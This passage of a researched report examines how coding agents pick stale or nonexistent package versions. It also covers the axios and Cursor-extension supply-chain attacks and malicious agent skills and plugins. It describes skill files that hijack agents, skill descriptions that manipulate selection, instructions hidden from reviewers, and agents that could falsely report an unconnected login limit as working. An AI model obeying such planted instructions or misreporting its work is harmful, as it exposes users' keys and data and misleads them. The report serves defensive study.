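| Cargo (Rust) | 3 of 26 | 2 of 25 |
| PyPI (Python) | 0 of 21 | 0 of 23 |
| npm (JavaScript) | 0 of 9 | 0 of 8 |
| All | 42 of 146 (29%) | 54 of 139 (39%) |

GitHub Actions, the service for automatic testing and release, accounts for most of the stale runs. It has no install command to look up a version, so both agents typed one from memory, such as "v4" for a component whose latest version was 7.0.1. Without GitHub Actions, the rates of stale runs are 10% for Opus and 22% for DeepSeek.

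For Python and JavaScript, the agents mostly used install commands that fetch the latest release. The npm result comes from few runs, but the researchers also ran every task with their remedy switched on and recorded what the agent tried first. With those included, there were 41 npm runs and 89 PyPI runs, and none had a stale entry.

Agents that looked up a version did not always choose the latest one. DeepSeek twice used a Java index that was out of date. In another run, it found that the newest release of a database connector was 26.7.0 but chose 9.7.0 "for predictability". Some old versions were sensible choices, for example where a project had to run on an old edition of Java.

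For a JavaScript site like the physiotherapist's, the agent would probably start with current packages. If it also set up automatic publishing, it would probably use GitHub Actions, and some of the GitHub Actions components would almost certainly be old.

### Why the rates differ so much

Two companies have published figures at least as alarming as PinTrace's. Endor Labs tested the coding tool Cursor with three models, according to the newsletter Resilient Cyber. *State of Dependency Management 2025* (Plate and Compagna, 2025) reports that 49% of the versions agents imported had known vulnerabilities, 34% did not exist, and only one in five was safe. Supply & Demand Chain Executive's *80% of AI-Suggested Dependencies Contain Risks* puts the vulnerable share at 44% to 49%, depending on the model.

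Sonatype's *From Guesswork to Grounded* reports that 27.76% of the versions GPT-5 recommended did not exist. The company gave the model 36,870 packages from business applications, with their current versions, and asked which version to upgrade each one to. The model couldn't look anything up. Of the versions it recommended with high confidence, 1.7% were nonexistent, compared with 47% of those it rated low-confidence.

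The studies count different things, so their percentages are not directly comparable.

| Source | What it counts | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues, version demanded | Tasks with at least one known-vulnerable version | 36.7–55.7% |
| Wang and colleagues, manifest | Tasks with at least one known-vulnerable version | 21.8–44.3% |
| Plate and Compagna | Versions with a known vulnerability | up to 49% |
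| Singla and colleagues, agents | Versions with a vulnerability already public | 2.46% |
| Sharma and colleagues | Runs with a stale version of the main package | 29% and 39% |
| Sonatype, GPT-5 | Recommended versions that do not exist | 27.76% |

The vulnerability rate per task is higher than the rate per version because a task counts as vulnerable if it includes even one vulnerable version. Suppose 15% of versions are vulnerable and a task needs four packages, each chosen independently. The chance that all four are safe is 0.85⁴, or about 52%, so about 48% of tasks contain at least one vulnerable version.

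The share of tasks with at least one vulnerable version is lower than this calculation suggests, because real choices are not independent. When the prompt required versions, about 41% of the versions GPT-5.4 gave were vulnerable, and it mentioned an average of 2.4 packages per task. If its choices had been independent, roughly 70% of its tasks would have included a vulnerable version, but only 46% did, because the vulnerable versions were concentrated in some of the tasks.

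The same arithmetic makes the Purdue figure less reassuring. If a booking site has 20 direct dependencies and each has a 2.46% chance of being vulnerable, the chance that at least one is vulnerable is about 39%. At the human rate of 1.64%, it is about 28%. Both estimates are rough, and indirect dependencies would raise them.

A stale version isn't necessarily vulnerable either. The latest release may have changed only a colour or a help page, so the 29% for Opus doesn't mean that 29% of its runs had a security hole. Some versions that aren't stale are also vulnerable, such as Django 6.0.1.

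The rates from Endor Labs and from Singla and colleagues at Purdue still differ by a factor of twenty, although both counted versions. The Purdue study examined changes to maintained projects, including routine updates, while Endor Labs tested recommendations. The Purdue study also excluded vulnerabilities that became public later, which may explain some of the gap. Endor Labs and Sonatype both sell tools that give agents current information about packages, so they benefit from reporting high rates. However, PinTrace shows that models that don't look up package information also do badly in academic tests.

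Sonatype's follow-up, *Making AI Software Development Safe at Machine Scale*, tested seven models on about 37,000 packages. Its results on invented versions were more encouraging, as the best models invented only about 6% of versions. However, the newest models recommended no change for about a third of packages. This was usually harmless because 93% to 95% of those packages had no known vulnerability, but the most cautious models left 800 to 900 critical and high-severity vulnerabilities in place.

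### Telling the model, or giving it the version

The physiotherapist could ask her agent to avoid versions with known vulnerabilities. Wang and colleagues tested this instruction on all ten models, and it lowered the share of affected tasks by at most 2.2 percentage points. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, the share rose from 50.5% to 54.8%.

They then put a specific version of each expected package into the prompt, choosing one without a known CVE where possible. The share of affected tasks fell from 46.2% to 10.9% for GPT-5.4 and from 50.5% to 15.0% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. After this change, the share ranged from 10.9% to 27.6% across the ten models. Some risk remained because about 9% of the packages had no release free of CVEs, and because models added packages not on the list.

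The test favoured the supplied versions, because the researchers chose them using the same vulnerability data they used for scoring. It also disadvantaged the instruction, because the models could not check versions. An agent with access to the registry can act on such a request. This may explain why, according to Resilient Cyber, asking for safe versions reduced the risk in Endor Labs' tests in Cursor, though not to zero. Plate and Compagna report that giving agents tools made dependencies three times safer.

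Sonatype gave GPT-5 Nano, a small and cheap model, access to its lookup service for current package data and tested it on 397 difficult packages. The share of invented versions fell from 88.9% to 6.8%. Claude Opus 4.6, a much larger model, invented 32% of versions without the lookup. GPT-5 Nano's drop is larger than it would be on ordinary packages, because over half the sample came from its earlier failures.

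### A check that the model cannot skip

An agent may have a lookup tool and not use it, or may ignore the answer. The industry group OpenSSF recommends instructing coding assistants to prefer the latest stable release, but Sharma and colleagues object that a prompt can't enforce this. Their program, YUL, uses a hook, which is a check that the agent's surrounding program runs at a fixed point and that the model cannot skip. In their example, the agent is working in Python:

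1. The agent decides that it needs outside packages and tries to write a manifest. The manifest asks for exactly version 1.26.4 of numpy (for numerical work), any version of pandas (for tables of data) below 3, and a package called numpyfast.
2. Before the file reaches the disk, the surrounding program hands its contents to YUL.
3. YUL looks up all three names in PyPI. The latest numpy is 2.5.4 and the latest pandas is 3.0.6, but numpyfast does not exist.
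4. YUL blocks the file and returns a message with the corrections: use numpy 2.5.4, accept pandas from 3.0.6 up to but not including 4, and replace numpyfast with a real package.
5. The agent corrects the manifest and tries again.
6. YUL repeats the check, and lets the file through only when every entry passes.

YUL also checks install commands that specify a version. It allows commands that don't, such as "npm install react", because they fetch the latest release.

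With the hook, Opus first tried an outdated version in 42 runs and ended on the latest release in 39 of them (93%). DeepSeek first tried an outdated version in 54 runs and ended on the latest release in 52 (96%). Two of the three Opus failures involved a section of a Rust manifest that YUL did not read, and in the third, Opus needed an older version for compatibility.

Both DeepSeek failures happened because the model suspected that the hook's message was a prompt injection, an instruction that an attacker hides in text the model will read. YUL was recommending releases newer than the model's training data. DeepSeek raised this suspicion in 9 of 30 GitHub Actions runs, but it usually went on to follow the recommendation, for example after checking the versions against GitHub's official list. Opus never objected. Claude Code tells its model to treat a hook's message as coming from the user,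 whereas OpenCode presented the same message as an error from an unknown source.

YUL prevents only some stale dependencies, although Sharma and colleagues describe it as a guarantee against them. It checks what the agent writes in the manifest, so it does not choose the versions of indirect dependencies. It also acts only while the agent is working, so if the physiotherapist leaves her site alone for a year, the versions will become stale without any new manifest to check.

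Sonatype estimates that moving every package in an existing business application to its latest release would take 314 hours of work, mainly because new versions change how packages behave. A new booking site has no old code to rewrite, so starting with current versions should be much easier for her agent.

### When the newest version was the dangerous one

YUL's rule is based on the assumption that the newest version is the safest, which is often reasonable. Sharma and colleagues cite a 2015 study in which systems with outdated dependencies were four times as likely to have security issues. But the newest version of a very popular JavaScript package was malware for nearly three hours on 31 March 2026.

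The package was axios, which apps use to send web requests and which had 101 million downloads a week (Willison, 2026, *Supply Chain Attack on Axios Pulls Malicious Dependency from npm*). *Axios Supply-Chain Attack* (Solar Designer, 2026) quotes the lead maintainer's account of how the attacker got in. The attacker posed as the founder of a real company and invited the maintainer to a convincing Slack workspace with fake staff profiles. During a video meeting, a message told him that something on his computer was out of date. He installed the missing item, which gave the attacker remote control of his computer and access to his npm account.

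The attacker published axios 1.14.1 at 00:21 UTC. Its source code was identical to that of version 1.14.0, according to Datadog Security Labs, but its manifest added a dependency called plain-crypto-js, a name resembling the genuine package crypto-js. The Cyber Security Agency of Singapore's *Advisory on Axios Supply Chain Attack via Compromised npm Account* (2026) says the dependency was designed to run malicious code after installation. The code stole passwords and keys and let the attacker control the machine.

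People outside the project noticed within about 40 minutes. They posted warnings on the axios project page, but the attacker used the maintainer's account to delete them. npm removed the malicious versions at 03:15.

An agent that ran "npm install axios" during those hours would have installed the malware, while one that typed an old version from memory would have avoided it. YUL would have blocked version 1.14.0 as stale and told the agent to use 1.14.1. A check against the CVE catalogue would probably not have helped either, because it lists only problems that someone has already reported.

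Even a model with no access to the registry can recommend a hijacked version. In Sonatype's first test, GPT-5 recommended color 5.0.1 and color-string 2.1.1, which attackers had published after the model's training data ended. GPT-5 can't have learned these version numbers, so it presumably guessed each package's next version, which happened to be the attackers' release.

### Waiting before installing a new release

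Many package managers now offer a cooldown, which holds back any release younger than a set age. In *A Difference Without a Distinction*, Santos-Grueiro (2026) reconstructed 12 attacks that used stolen accounts or publishing keys, including the one on axios. A strict one-day cooldown would have kept out 36 of the 41 malicious releases in those attacks.

The sample includes only publicly reported attacks, so it misses any that nobody has discovered, and those might have lasted much longer than a day. Waiting also works only if somebody else finds the problem in the meantime. In the axios case, a one-day wait would have been more than enough.

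The JavaScript package manager pnpm introduced the setting in September 2025, and npm followed in February 2026, according to *package managers need to cool down* (2026). So npm users who knew about the setting could already have protected themselves from the axios attack. Since version 11, pnpm has waited one day by default, but Santos-Grueiro notes that this default is loose because it accepts a release less than a day old if no older one fits the request.

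That exception matters for an agent with a hook like YUL. If the manifest accepts any axios version from 1.14.0 onwards, pnpm can choose the older release. If the hook makes the agent specify exactly 1.14.1, no older release fits, and pnpm would install the malicious release by default. A strict wait would block 1.14.1, but the hook would still reject the older release that pnpm allows.

A waiting period also delays security fixes. Attackers were breaking into systems within two days of the React2Shell announcement, so a site that waited a week for the fixed version would have been open to attack for most of that time. The waiting period therefore needs an exception for releases that fix a known vulnerability. pnpm lets users exempt particular packages or versions, but the physiotherapist would have to know that a fix existed.

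Santos-Grueiro also tested whether software can distinguish legitimate fixes from hijacked releases by how they were published. An optional rule in the package manager pnpm rejects a release if the evidence of its origin is weaker than it was for earlier releases, for example because someone uploaded it by hand instead of through the project's usual automated process. The rule blocked the latest versions of 16 of the 1,000 most popular npm packages, 14 of them because of a single genuine security fix that a maintainer had uploaded by hand. It would also miss most attacks, because only 17.5% of attacked packages had such evidence to begin with.

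For ordinary updates, waiting a day or even a week is a short delay compared with the 9 to 31 months by which the versions models recall lag behind their training data, though Sharma and colleagues warn that waiting periods leave projects on stale versions for longer. A better hook would recommend the newest release that is at least a few days old and has no known vulnerability, and would skip the wait for urgent fixes. Nobody seems to have tested such a rule with coding agents. An app builder could apply the rule to every site it hosts and repeat the check after publication, when the physiotherapist is no longer asking the agent for anything.

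## Plugins, skills and extensions for the agent itself

Checks on packages and versions protect the booking site, but they don't cover add-ons that the physiotherapist installs in the agent. A dependency is part of the site, so it runs on the site's server or in patients' browsers, and usually runs on her own computer only while the agent is installing and testing it. An add-on is active whenever she uses the agent, on any project, and can often access whatever she can access on her laptop, including letters to patients that have nothing to do with the site.

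An editor extension is a program that adds a feature to a code editor. It runs with the user's permissions, so it can read and change her files, start other programs and send data over the internet.

A skill is a folder of instructions for the agent, sometimes with scripts. *Under the Hood of SKILL.md* (2026) explains that the agent first sees only a short description and opens the rest when it needs it. Even a skill without scripts can do harm, because the agent may follow its instructions using its own access to files, commands and saved passwords. Unit 42 points out that nothing separates a skill from the agent's authority. Models don't reliably stop malicious skills either. In *Malicious Skill Files and the Agent Plugins Supply Chain* (2026), Yang and colleagues tested 2,826 malicious skill files. The attacks succeeded about 96% of the time on Gemini CLI and 72% to 74% on another agent,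 Qwen Code.

An MCP server connects the agent to an outside tool, such as a calendar or a database, through a shared standard called the Model Context Protocol. If the server runs on the physiotherapist's laptop, it is an ordinary program with her permissions. If it runs elsewhere, it can't open her files directly, but it receives whatever the agent sends, and its replies can influence what the agent does next. Red Hat (2026) warns that the server's operator can change those replies at any time without review.

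A plugin can bundle several skills and MCP connections, so one installation may add all of them. A hosted app builder runs the agent on the provider's computers, which keeps add-ons away from the user's laptop but not from the project and its keys.

### Eleven hours in Cursor's marketplace

Cursor is a code editor with its own agent, but people can add other agents, including Anthropic's Claude Code, through extensions. On 29 October 2026, Cursor's marketplace served a tampered copy of the Claude Code extension from about 2:27 a.m. to 1:35 p.m. Pacific time, according to Cursor's *Security notice*. Cursor then removed the copy and temporarily closed the whole marketplace. It estimates that at most 5,000 users received the malicious copy.

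Cursor's *An update on our recent security incident*, published on 13 November, traces the attack to a key that Cursor had given to Fireworks AI, a supplier that trained and ran models for it. Fireworks exposed the key, and the attacker used it to copy stored records of coding sessions. A few records still contained passwords or keys. The attacker used these to get into other services that Cursor used, and found a credential there that let him place altered files directly in the marketplace's cache, its store of files ready for download. This explanation and the figure of 5,000 come from Cursor. Le Monde Informatique's *Cursor : une clé volée chez Fireworks AI à l'origine d'une cyberattaque* (2026) also attributes the explanation to the company.

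Anthropic did not publish the malicious copy, which never appeared in Open VSX, the public registry that supplies Cursor's marketplace. Unlike the axios attacker, who needed the publisher's account, this attacker needed only access to a store between the publisher and the user. The physiotherapist's mistake would have been to trust the marketplace to deliver the file Anthropic had released, and checking the extension's name, publisher and age would not have revealed the problem.

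The added code collected and sent the attacker details such as the computer's name, the user's name and email address, and the names of the folders in use. It also tried to let him log in later through SSH, a standard way to control a computer remotely. *Malicious Claude Code Extension Served in Cursor Supply Chain Attack* (Arghire, 2026) describes the same two aims. On most computers the remote login failed because the extension lacked the administrator rights needed to switch on the SSH service. But the code still added the attacker's key to the list of keys allowed to log in, and installed a script that retried the connection about once a minute until the hosting company took the attacker's server offline.

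Cursor published a notice on its blog and on X, and contacted affected users by email and in the editor. The notice is dated 29 October, although Cursor's later account gives the 30th. At first, the notice named only version 2.1.313 and said there was no evidence that others were affected. Cursor's *セキュリティに関するお知らせ*, the Japanese edition, lists 2.1.312 as malicious too and shows that the company clarified the affected versions at 11:30 a.m. on 30 October. Someone with 2.1.312 who read the original notice could reasonably have concluded they were safe.

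The script could keep running after the extension was uninstalled. Cursor provided a command that looked for the attacker's key, and it also provided scripts that removed what the malware had installed. The physiotherapist could probably have pasted in the command, which reported in plain English whether her computer was affected. If it was, she would also have had to replace every password and key the computer could reach, after deciding whether to rebuild it. She may not know which keys her agent has created for the database, email and hosting. Asking Claude Code for help would have meant relying on the extension that the attacker had tampered with.

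### Copied skills that later turned malicious

A marketplace that delivers exactly what the publisher supplied can still spread malware if the publisher is the attacker. Zenity Labs' *Attackers Target Agents via The Skill Supply Chain* describes a case on skills.sh, Vercel's registry of skills. On 2 July 2026, someone copied the whole source of Paperclip, a popular AI tool, to an account with a similar name. By 5 July the copied skills were on skills.sh, still harmless. On 11 July the attacker added malicious instructions to them, and they were among the registry's trending skills that day. They stayed up until 2 August, when Vercel and GitHub removed them within 12 hours of hearing from Zenity Labs.

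By then the registry showed more than 1.7 million installs. The total combines the counts for several related skills, so one user could account for many installs, and Zenity Labs does not know how many people were affected. Some of the installs may not have been genuine, since the first listing already showed 2,264 installs for one skill three days after the attacker set up the account.

An agent that followed the instructions ran a program that looked for passwords and keys in more than 100 places. These included settings for Supabase and Vercel and the files where small projects often keep their database key. An attacker could therefore have got into the booking site's database through a skill, even if every package in the site was safe.

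The same attacker also uploaded malicious packages to PyPI twice. Defenders spotted one in under two hours and the other within an hour, whereas the skills stayed malicious for 22 days. This is probably partly because security companies have long scanned packages for malicious code, while the skills contained written instructions to fetch it from elsewhere.

In this case, users trusted a name and an install count that the skills had begun to build up while they were harmless. A waiting period of a few days, like those for new package releases, would have ended long before Zenity Labs warned about the skills. Removing the skills from the registry didn't delete them from users' computers either, and TechRadar's *Experts warn malicious AI skills are hitting more victims than ever* notes that people had to do this themselves.

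Estimates of how many skills are malicious vary widely. Snyk's *Exploring the Threat Landscape of Agent Skills* confirmed malicious content in 76 of 3,984 skills (1.9%) from two registries. In February 2026, the security company Koi counted 824 malicious skills among more than 10,700 (just under 8%) on one of those registries, ClawHub, which serves the OpenClaw agent. *When Your AI Coding Agent Becomes the Attack Vector* (Trent, 2026) cites an analysis of nearly 100,000 skills that confirmed 157 as malicious (about 0.16%). The studies covered different registries and probably used different standards of proof. The percentages also describe listed skills rather than installs, and the Paperclip copies show that a few malicious skills can become popular.

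### Plugin4Shell and the unchecked version

Marketplaces can "pin" a plugin to stop its publisher from changing its code after review. They record a 40-character identifier for the version that a reviewer approved, and the agent should install only that version. In September 2026, AIR's *Plugin4Shell* reported that Claude Code, Codex, GitHub Copilot and Gemini CLI requested the pinned version but never checked that they had received it. Anyone who controlled a plugin's source could make the agent install different code while the agent still reported the approved version.

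The user didn't have to click on anything because Claude Code and Codex update plugins automatically by default, as Trent notes. An attacker could therefore replace a harmless plugin months after someone installed it. The reviewer and the marketplace might both have done their jobs. The mistake was to trust the agent to check that what it installed matched what the reviewer had approved.

AIR told the companies in June. According to *Plugin4Shell* (Constantin, 2026), Anthropic and OpenAI had released fixes by 21 September, but Microsoft had not. Google did not intend to fix Gemini CLI because it was retiring the product.

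The "millions of agents affected" in AIR's headline are agents that were vulnerable, not ones that attackers had taken over. To exploit the flaw, an attacker had to control the source of a plugin that people already used. AIR benefits from the alarm because it sells a marketplace and a filter for add-ons, which it says were not affected. Still, two of the companies changed their products in response, which is good evidence that the flaw was real.

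### Who chose the add-on

People who received the tampered extension had chosen Claude Code themselves, that day or earlier, but the marketplace determined which file they got. With Plugin4Shell, too, a user's decision to install a plugin covered later versions she never saw. In the Paperclip case, the install counts do not show whether people or agents picked the skills.

Agents routinely choose among installed skills. *Implicit Manipulation for Skill Selection in LLM Agents with Semantic Matching* (2026) explains that agents match the user's request against each skill's description, so the wording of a description can affect which skill they use. If the physiotherapist installs ten skills, she may not know which one handled her request.

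Agents can also look for new skills, because registries let both agents and people search for and install them. *MetaCascade* (2026) tested two agents and found that a malicious skill's description could get the skill shortlisted and then selected. These experiments show that an agent searching an open registry can make a dangerous choice, but not how often agents search one without being asked.

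There is much less evidence from everyday use. In a post written in the voice of an OpenClaw agent, Koi describes ClawHub as a place where these agents go to pick up new abilities. Nobody seems to have measured how often coding agents install add-ons their users did not request.

The editor can also influence the choice. Koi found that Cursor and several similar editors recommended extensions that did not exist in Open VSX, according to Cybersecurity Help's *AI-powered VS Code forks expose developers to extension supply chain risks*. The editors had inherited the recommendations from Microsoft, whose marketplace does have those extensions. An attacker could have registered the missing names, much as in slopsquatting, although no model had invented them.

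### Protections that don't depend on the user's judgement

The table compares how far three common protections would have helped in these cases, assuming they worked as intended.

| Protection | Tampered extension | Copied skills | Plugin4Shell | What the user has to judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marketplace review of every change | No, the file bypassed review | Yes, if the reviewer noticed | No, the agent could install other code | Nothing if the marketplace blocks failures, but a lot if it only labels them |
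| Publisher's signature, checked automatically | Yes | No, the attacker was the publisher | Only if the attacker lacked the signing key | Whether the publisher is the right one |
| Restricted permissions | Less damage | Less damage | Less damage | Nothing if limits are on by default, but a lot if the agent keeps asking |

Marketplace review requires the least from users when it blocks dangerous add-ons outright, but registries sometimes only display the result. The skills.sh page for *azure-hybrid-lateral* (2026), for example, shows the word "Fail" above codes such as "W007" and a description of "insecure credential handling". The physiotherapist would understand "Fail" but might not know what to make of a milder warning.

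Reviewers can also miss malicious skills. *A fake AI agent skill passed every security scanner* (Constantin, June 2026) reports a test in which AIR's harmless fake skill passed scanners from Cisco and NVIDIA and, by AIR's own count, reached 26,000 agents. *Anatomy of a Malicious AI Skill* (Hoppe, 2026) follows the traces on GitHub and explains that the skill linked to outside instructions, which AIR changed after the review. *How Some Malicious AI Skills Hide Instructions from Reviewers* (VirusTotal, 2026) analyzed 35,878 skills and found some that deliberately hide instructions from reviewers. *Fake Claude Code skills install a Windows password stealer* (Zahn) reports that one such skill was still listed on skills.sh after passing three scans.

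Better automated checks may help. Unit 42 built one that compares what a skill is supposed to do with what its code and instructions do. Most skills showed some mismatch, usually because of careless documentation. If a marketplace showed users a warning for every mismatch, they would soon learn to ignore the warnings, so an expert still has to sort the dangerous mismatches from the rest. Zenity (2026) offers a free service that runs skills in an isolated environment and monitors their behavior, which could catch instructions that look harmless when read.

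A digital signature shows that a file came from the holder of a particular key and that nobody has changed it since. If Anthropic had signed the extension and Cursor's editor had refused any copy without a valid signature, the tampered version would not have installed, and the physiotherapist would not have needed to know that signatures exist. But a signature would not show her that the account offering Paperclip skills is an impostor. ramimac.me's *Agent Skill Supply Chain Risks* quotes Anthropic's advice to use skills only from trusted sources, and notes that anyone can call a skill "verified" or "official".

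Restricted permissions work even when nobody has recognised the attack. In the Cursor incident, the lack of administrator rights stopped the remote login on most computers without any decision by the user. An agent's maker could go further and limit the agent and its add-ons by default to the project folder and a short list of internet addresses. If the agent instead asks permission for each action, the user has to judge requests she doesn't understand, and will probably approve them to get the site finished.

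Even a strict limit leaves the project exposed, because the agent needs access to the code and usually to a database key. The physiotherapist's patients would be safer if that key opened only a test database with invented names and the agent never received the key to the real one.

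## Security settings that the user did not mention

The physiotherapist didn't ask for a limit on wrong password attempts because she didn't know a login could have one. Checking the packages, versions and add-ons would not reveal that the limit was missing. *The Security Decisions Claude Code and Codex Make* (Ong and Vikati, 2026) tested which protections agents add when a request specifies the features and leaves most of the security to them.

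### Six requests and 33 tests

Claude Code, running Opus 4.6, and Codex, running GPT-5.4, each built the same web app three times in FastAPI and three times in Next.js 14, for a total of 12 sessions. In each session, the agent received six requests in a fixed order and worked on the same code throughout. The requests covered user accounts, file uploads, search, administrator functions, signed messages from an outside service, and preparing the app for public use.

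The requests were precise about features. For example, users could upload only two types of file, up to 50 MB, and "should only see their own jobs" (the records that the app stored). The requests did not specify how to protect passwords or whether to limit login attempts.

Scripts then ran 33 tests on each finished app. Twenty-five checked requirements stated in the requests, such as refusing a file called "test.exe" or keeping ordinary users out of the administrator pages. If the app failed one of these, the agent had not done what it was told. The other eight checked protections that no request had mentioned, so a failure meant only that the agent had not added them unasked.

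The physiotherapist is worse off than this split suggests. A programmer wrote the line about users seeing only their own jobs. The physiotherapist would probably not think to write the equivalent for patients and appointments, so she would leave several of the 25 stated requirements unstated. The experiment doesn't show how often agents would meet them without being told.

### What the agents added unasked

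Three of the eight protections are headers, short instructions that a server sends to the visitor's browser along with a page. For each agent, the table shows how many of its six sessions included each protection.

| Protection | What it prevents | Claude Code | Codex |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocking path traversal | A visitor using a file name such as "../../settings" to reach files outside the upload folder | 6 | 6 |
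| Hiding which accounts exist | A stranger learning from the app's replies which email addresses have accounts | 6 | 6 |
| Handling negative page numbers | A search for page −1 causing an error | 6 | 6 |
| Refusing weak passwords | A user choosing the password "a" | 2 | 1 |
| Limiting login attempts (rate limiting) | A program guessing passwords as fast as the server can answer | 0 | 0 |
| X-Content-Type-Options header | A browser treating an uploaded file as another type, such as a script | 0 | 0 |
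| X-Frame-Options header | Another website showing the page invisibly and tricking a user into clicking its buttons | 0 | 0 |
| Strict-Transport-Security header | A browser returning to the site over an unencrypted connection | 0 | 0 |

The three protections that always appeared are probably by-products of writing the feature in the usual way. For instance, an app has to give each uploaded file a name, and the request told the agents to put the job's number in it. A login limit, by contrast, is extra code that every feature can work without.

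In nine of the 12 sessions, the app accepted "a" as a password. Claude Code did use bcrypt, a respected method of scrambling passwords before storing them. Scrambling helps protect passwords if somebody steals the database, but it doesn't stop anyone from guessing them through the login page. Even at two guesses a second, a program could try about 170,000 passwords in a day, enough to combine a thousand common first names with every birth year of the past century.

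For a booking site, the lack of a login limit matters more than the lack of the headers, which mostly reduce the damage when something else has gone wrong. Ong and Vikati point out that many companies limit logins outside the app, for example through Cloudflare, and that their result shows only that the agents did not build a limit into the app itself. The physiotherapist would have to know that she needs a limit and then find out whether her host supplies one.

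### How much the framework did

On the 25 stated requirements, the framework made a much bigger difference than the agent. With FastAPI, Claude Code passed 96% of the tests in every session and Codex passed 92%. With Next.js, Claude Code averaged 73% (60%, 68% and 92% in individual sessions) and Codex averaged 75% (56%, 80% and 88%).

The last request shows how a framework can help. In it, the agents had to let only one other website use the app from a visitor's browser, through a setting called CORS. Before sending certain requests, the browser checks with the server whether that website has permission. FastAPI includes a component that responds to this check, and the agent only has to supply the permitted address, in about four lines of code. Next.js 14 has no such component, so the agents wrote their own, and at least two of Codex's three versions responded incorrectly.

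Uploads followed the same pattern. In two of its three Next.js sessions, Claude Code produced an app that accepted an .exe file, although the request allowed only .csv and .json files.

Claude Code's scores on the two frameworks differed by 23 points, and Codex's by 17. Each test is worth four points, so Claude Code failed almost six more tests in an average Next.js session than in an average FastAPI one. Ong and Vikati then left out six tests that are easier to pass on FastAPI because the framework, or a package usually used with it, handles what they test. The 23-point gap fell to about 12. They attribute the remaining gap to the agents writing weaker code without that help.

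Part of the remainder may have another cause. In Ong and Vikati's basic check that each app worked, all six FastAPI apps passed and all six Next.js apps failed. A feature that doesn't work can fail a security test without letting anyone in. For example, a CORS mistake tends to lock out the permitted website. A fault from the first request can also break later work that depends on it.

A framework's defaults can also expose information. FastAPI automatically publishes a description of every address in the app and the data each one accepts. This description shows an attacker what he could target, but doesn't give him access. Both agents left it online, even after being asked to prepare the app for public use.

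### How far 12 sessions can be trusted

Three sessions per combination are too few to rank the agents. Their averages on Next.js differ by two points, while individual sessions ranged from 56% to 92%. The four-point difference on FastAPI comes from a single test. Ong and Vikati attribute it to the format in which Codex stored scrambled passwords, but elsewhere they write that Codex's method passes that test.

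The finding about login limits is more reliable. If agents added a limit in one in five sessions, the chance of seeing none in 12 independent sessions would be about 7%. So these two agents probably add one rarely, at least for requests like these.

The report's text also doesn't match its table of sessions. The text says Claude Code used bcrypt in six Python sessions and six Next.js sessions, but it had only three of each. The counts for the packages that create login tokens don't match either. In the table, Claude Code used an established package in all six of its sessions. Codex used an established package in three sessions and wrote the code itself in two, and the remaining session is unclear. These discrepancies don't affect the count of protections, which is the same in the text and the table.

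### Two more tests with no security instructions

DryRun Security, which sells an AI tool for reviewing code, ran a similar test with three agents: Claude Code with Sonnet 4.6, Codex with GPT-5.2, and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Help Net Security's *AI coding agents keep repeating decade-old security mistakes* describes the two apps the agents built: one for recording children's allergies and family contacts, and an online racing game. The specifications were realistic and contained no security guidance. Each agent added one feature at a time, and DryRun's tool checked every change, finding at least one vulnerability in 26 of 30.

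That 87% is not comparable with Amplifying's scores, because DryRun counts a change as vulnerable if it has a single flaw, even when the change adds a whole login system. DryRun also used its own product to check the code. The company says the tool finds 88% of planted vulnerabilities, but that figure doesn't measure how many of its reports are false alarms. The finished apps had between six and 13 issues each, and the allergy app had started with nine.

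The most widespread flaw was broken access control, mainly sensitive or destructive operations that anyone could carry out without logging in. It appeared in both apps from all three agents. In Amplifying's FastAPI apps, where the request had specified who could do what, the agents kept ordinary users off the administrator pages every time. The contrast suggests that the physiotherapist's single-sentence request would leave other protections besides login limits to chance.

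DryRun also found that every project contained code for limiting requests, but no agent had connected it to the app. If the physiotherapist asked whether her site limited login attempts, an agent that found this unconnected code might wrongly tell her that it did.

Tenzai, a security company with its own AI hacking tool, had five agents build three apps each. One of the agents was Replit, an app builder that somebody like the physiotherapist might use. SecurityWeek's *Vibe Coding Tested* reports 69 vulnerabilities in the 15 apps. None of the apps had an exploitable SQL injection flaw, which is consistent with Amplifying's results. Agents seem to have learned the standard way to write a safe database query because they can use it every time they write one.

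The agents did much worse on protections that need a separate decision. According to the abstract of the researchers' talk at AppSec Day Israel (2026), login limits, security headers and defences against cross-site request forgery were missing almost everywhere, and the agents had mostly not tried to add them. People verified every finding, so false alarms are less of a concern than in DryRun's test.

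### Why the scanners found nothing

Ong and Vikati ran four static scanners on all 12 apps. Bandit and Semgrep search code for known dangerous patterns, and pip-audit and npm audit compare packages with lists of known vulnerabilities. The scanners reported no problems, even though none of the apps limited login attempts.

A pattern scanner can flag a dangerous line, such as a database command open to SQL injection, but a missing login limit leaves no line to flag. The scanner also can't determine whether the limit is needed, because the host may already provide one. DryRun's unconnected code is even harder to detect, because the right lines are present but the one that should connect them, possibly in a different file, is missing.

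Testing a running app can reveal a missing security setting, but only if the tester knows what to try. Nuclei, an automatic scanner for running apps, identified the server software on the FastAPI apps and found nothing else. The researchers found the missing limit on login attempts with a script that made 20 failed attempts in quick succession and checked whether the app slowed it down.

The clean results are also partly due to the requests, because Amplifying told the agents to keep the key that signs login tokens outside the code. Andročec (2026), in *Vibe Coding and Web Application Security*, had Claude Opus 4.8 build six small apps without any such instruction. In two of them, a key written into the code would have let an attacker forge logins, including an administrator's. Three apps stored passwords as plain text.

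Andročec built each app a second time with security requirements and confirmed 75 weaknesses across the 12 versions. Of these, 28 were found only by static scanners, 24 only by tests of the running app, 11 only by manual testing, and 12 by more than one method. Scanners are therefore worth running, and an app builder could run them for all its users. But no scanner showed that an attacker could exploit the worst flaw, which allowed forged logins in a task-management app, and a person had to test this by trying to forge one.

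### Asking for security

Users could ask for a secure app. Vero and colleagues found that general security reminders had mixed results in benchmarks, but those tests mostly score the code for particular features. A request made at the start of a new app might have more effect on settings.

In *The Illusion of Secure LLM Code*, Singh, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) compared four ways of asking for a small website with a login. They used five combinations of tool and model, including Codex with GPT-5.3 and GitHub Copilot with Claude Sonnet 4.6. Even the plain request asked for a "production-ready" site. The second added only the word "secure", and the third also included login guidelines from NIST, the US standards agency. In the fourth, the researchers had each agent audit its own code against those guidelines and fix what was missing. The table shows how many of the five combinations produced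 two of the protections that Amplifying had found missing.

| Request | Locks an account after repeated failures | Sends the X-Frame-Options header |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| With the word "secure" | 1 of 5 | 1 of 5 |
| With NIST's guidelines | 4 of 5 | 2 of 5 |
| After a self-audit | 5 of 5 | 2 of 5 |

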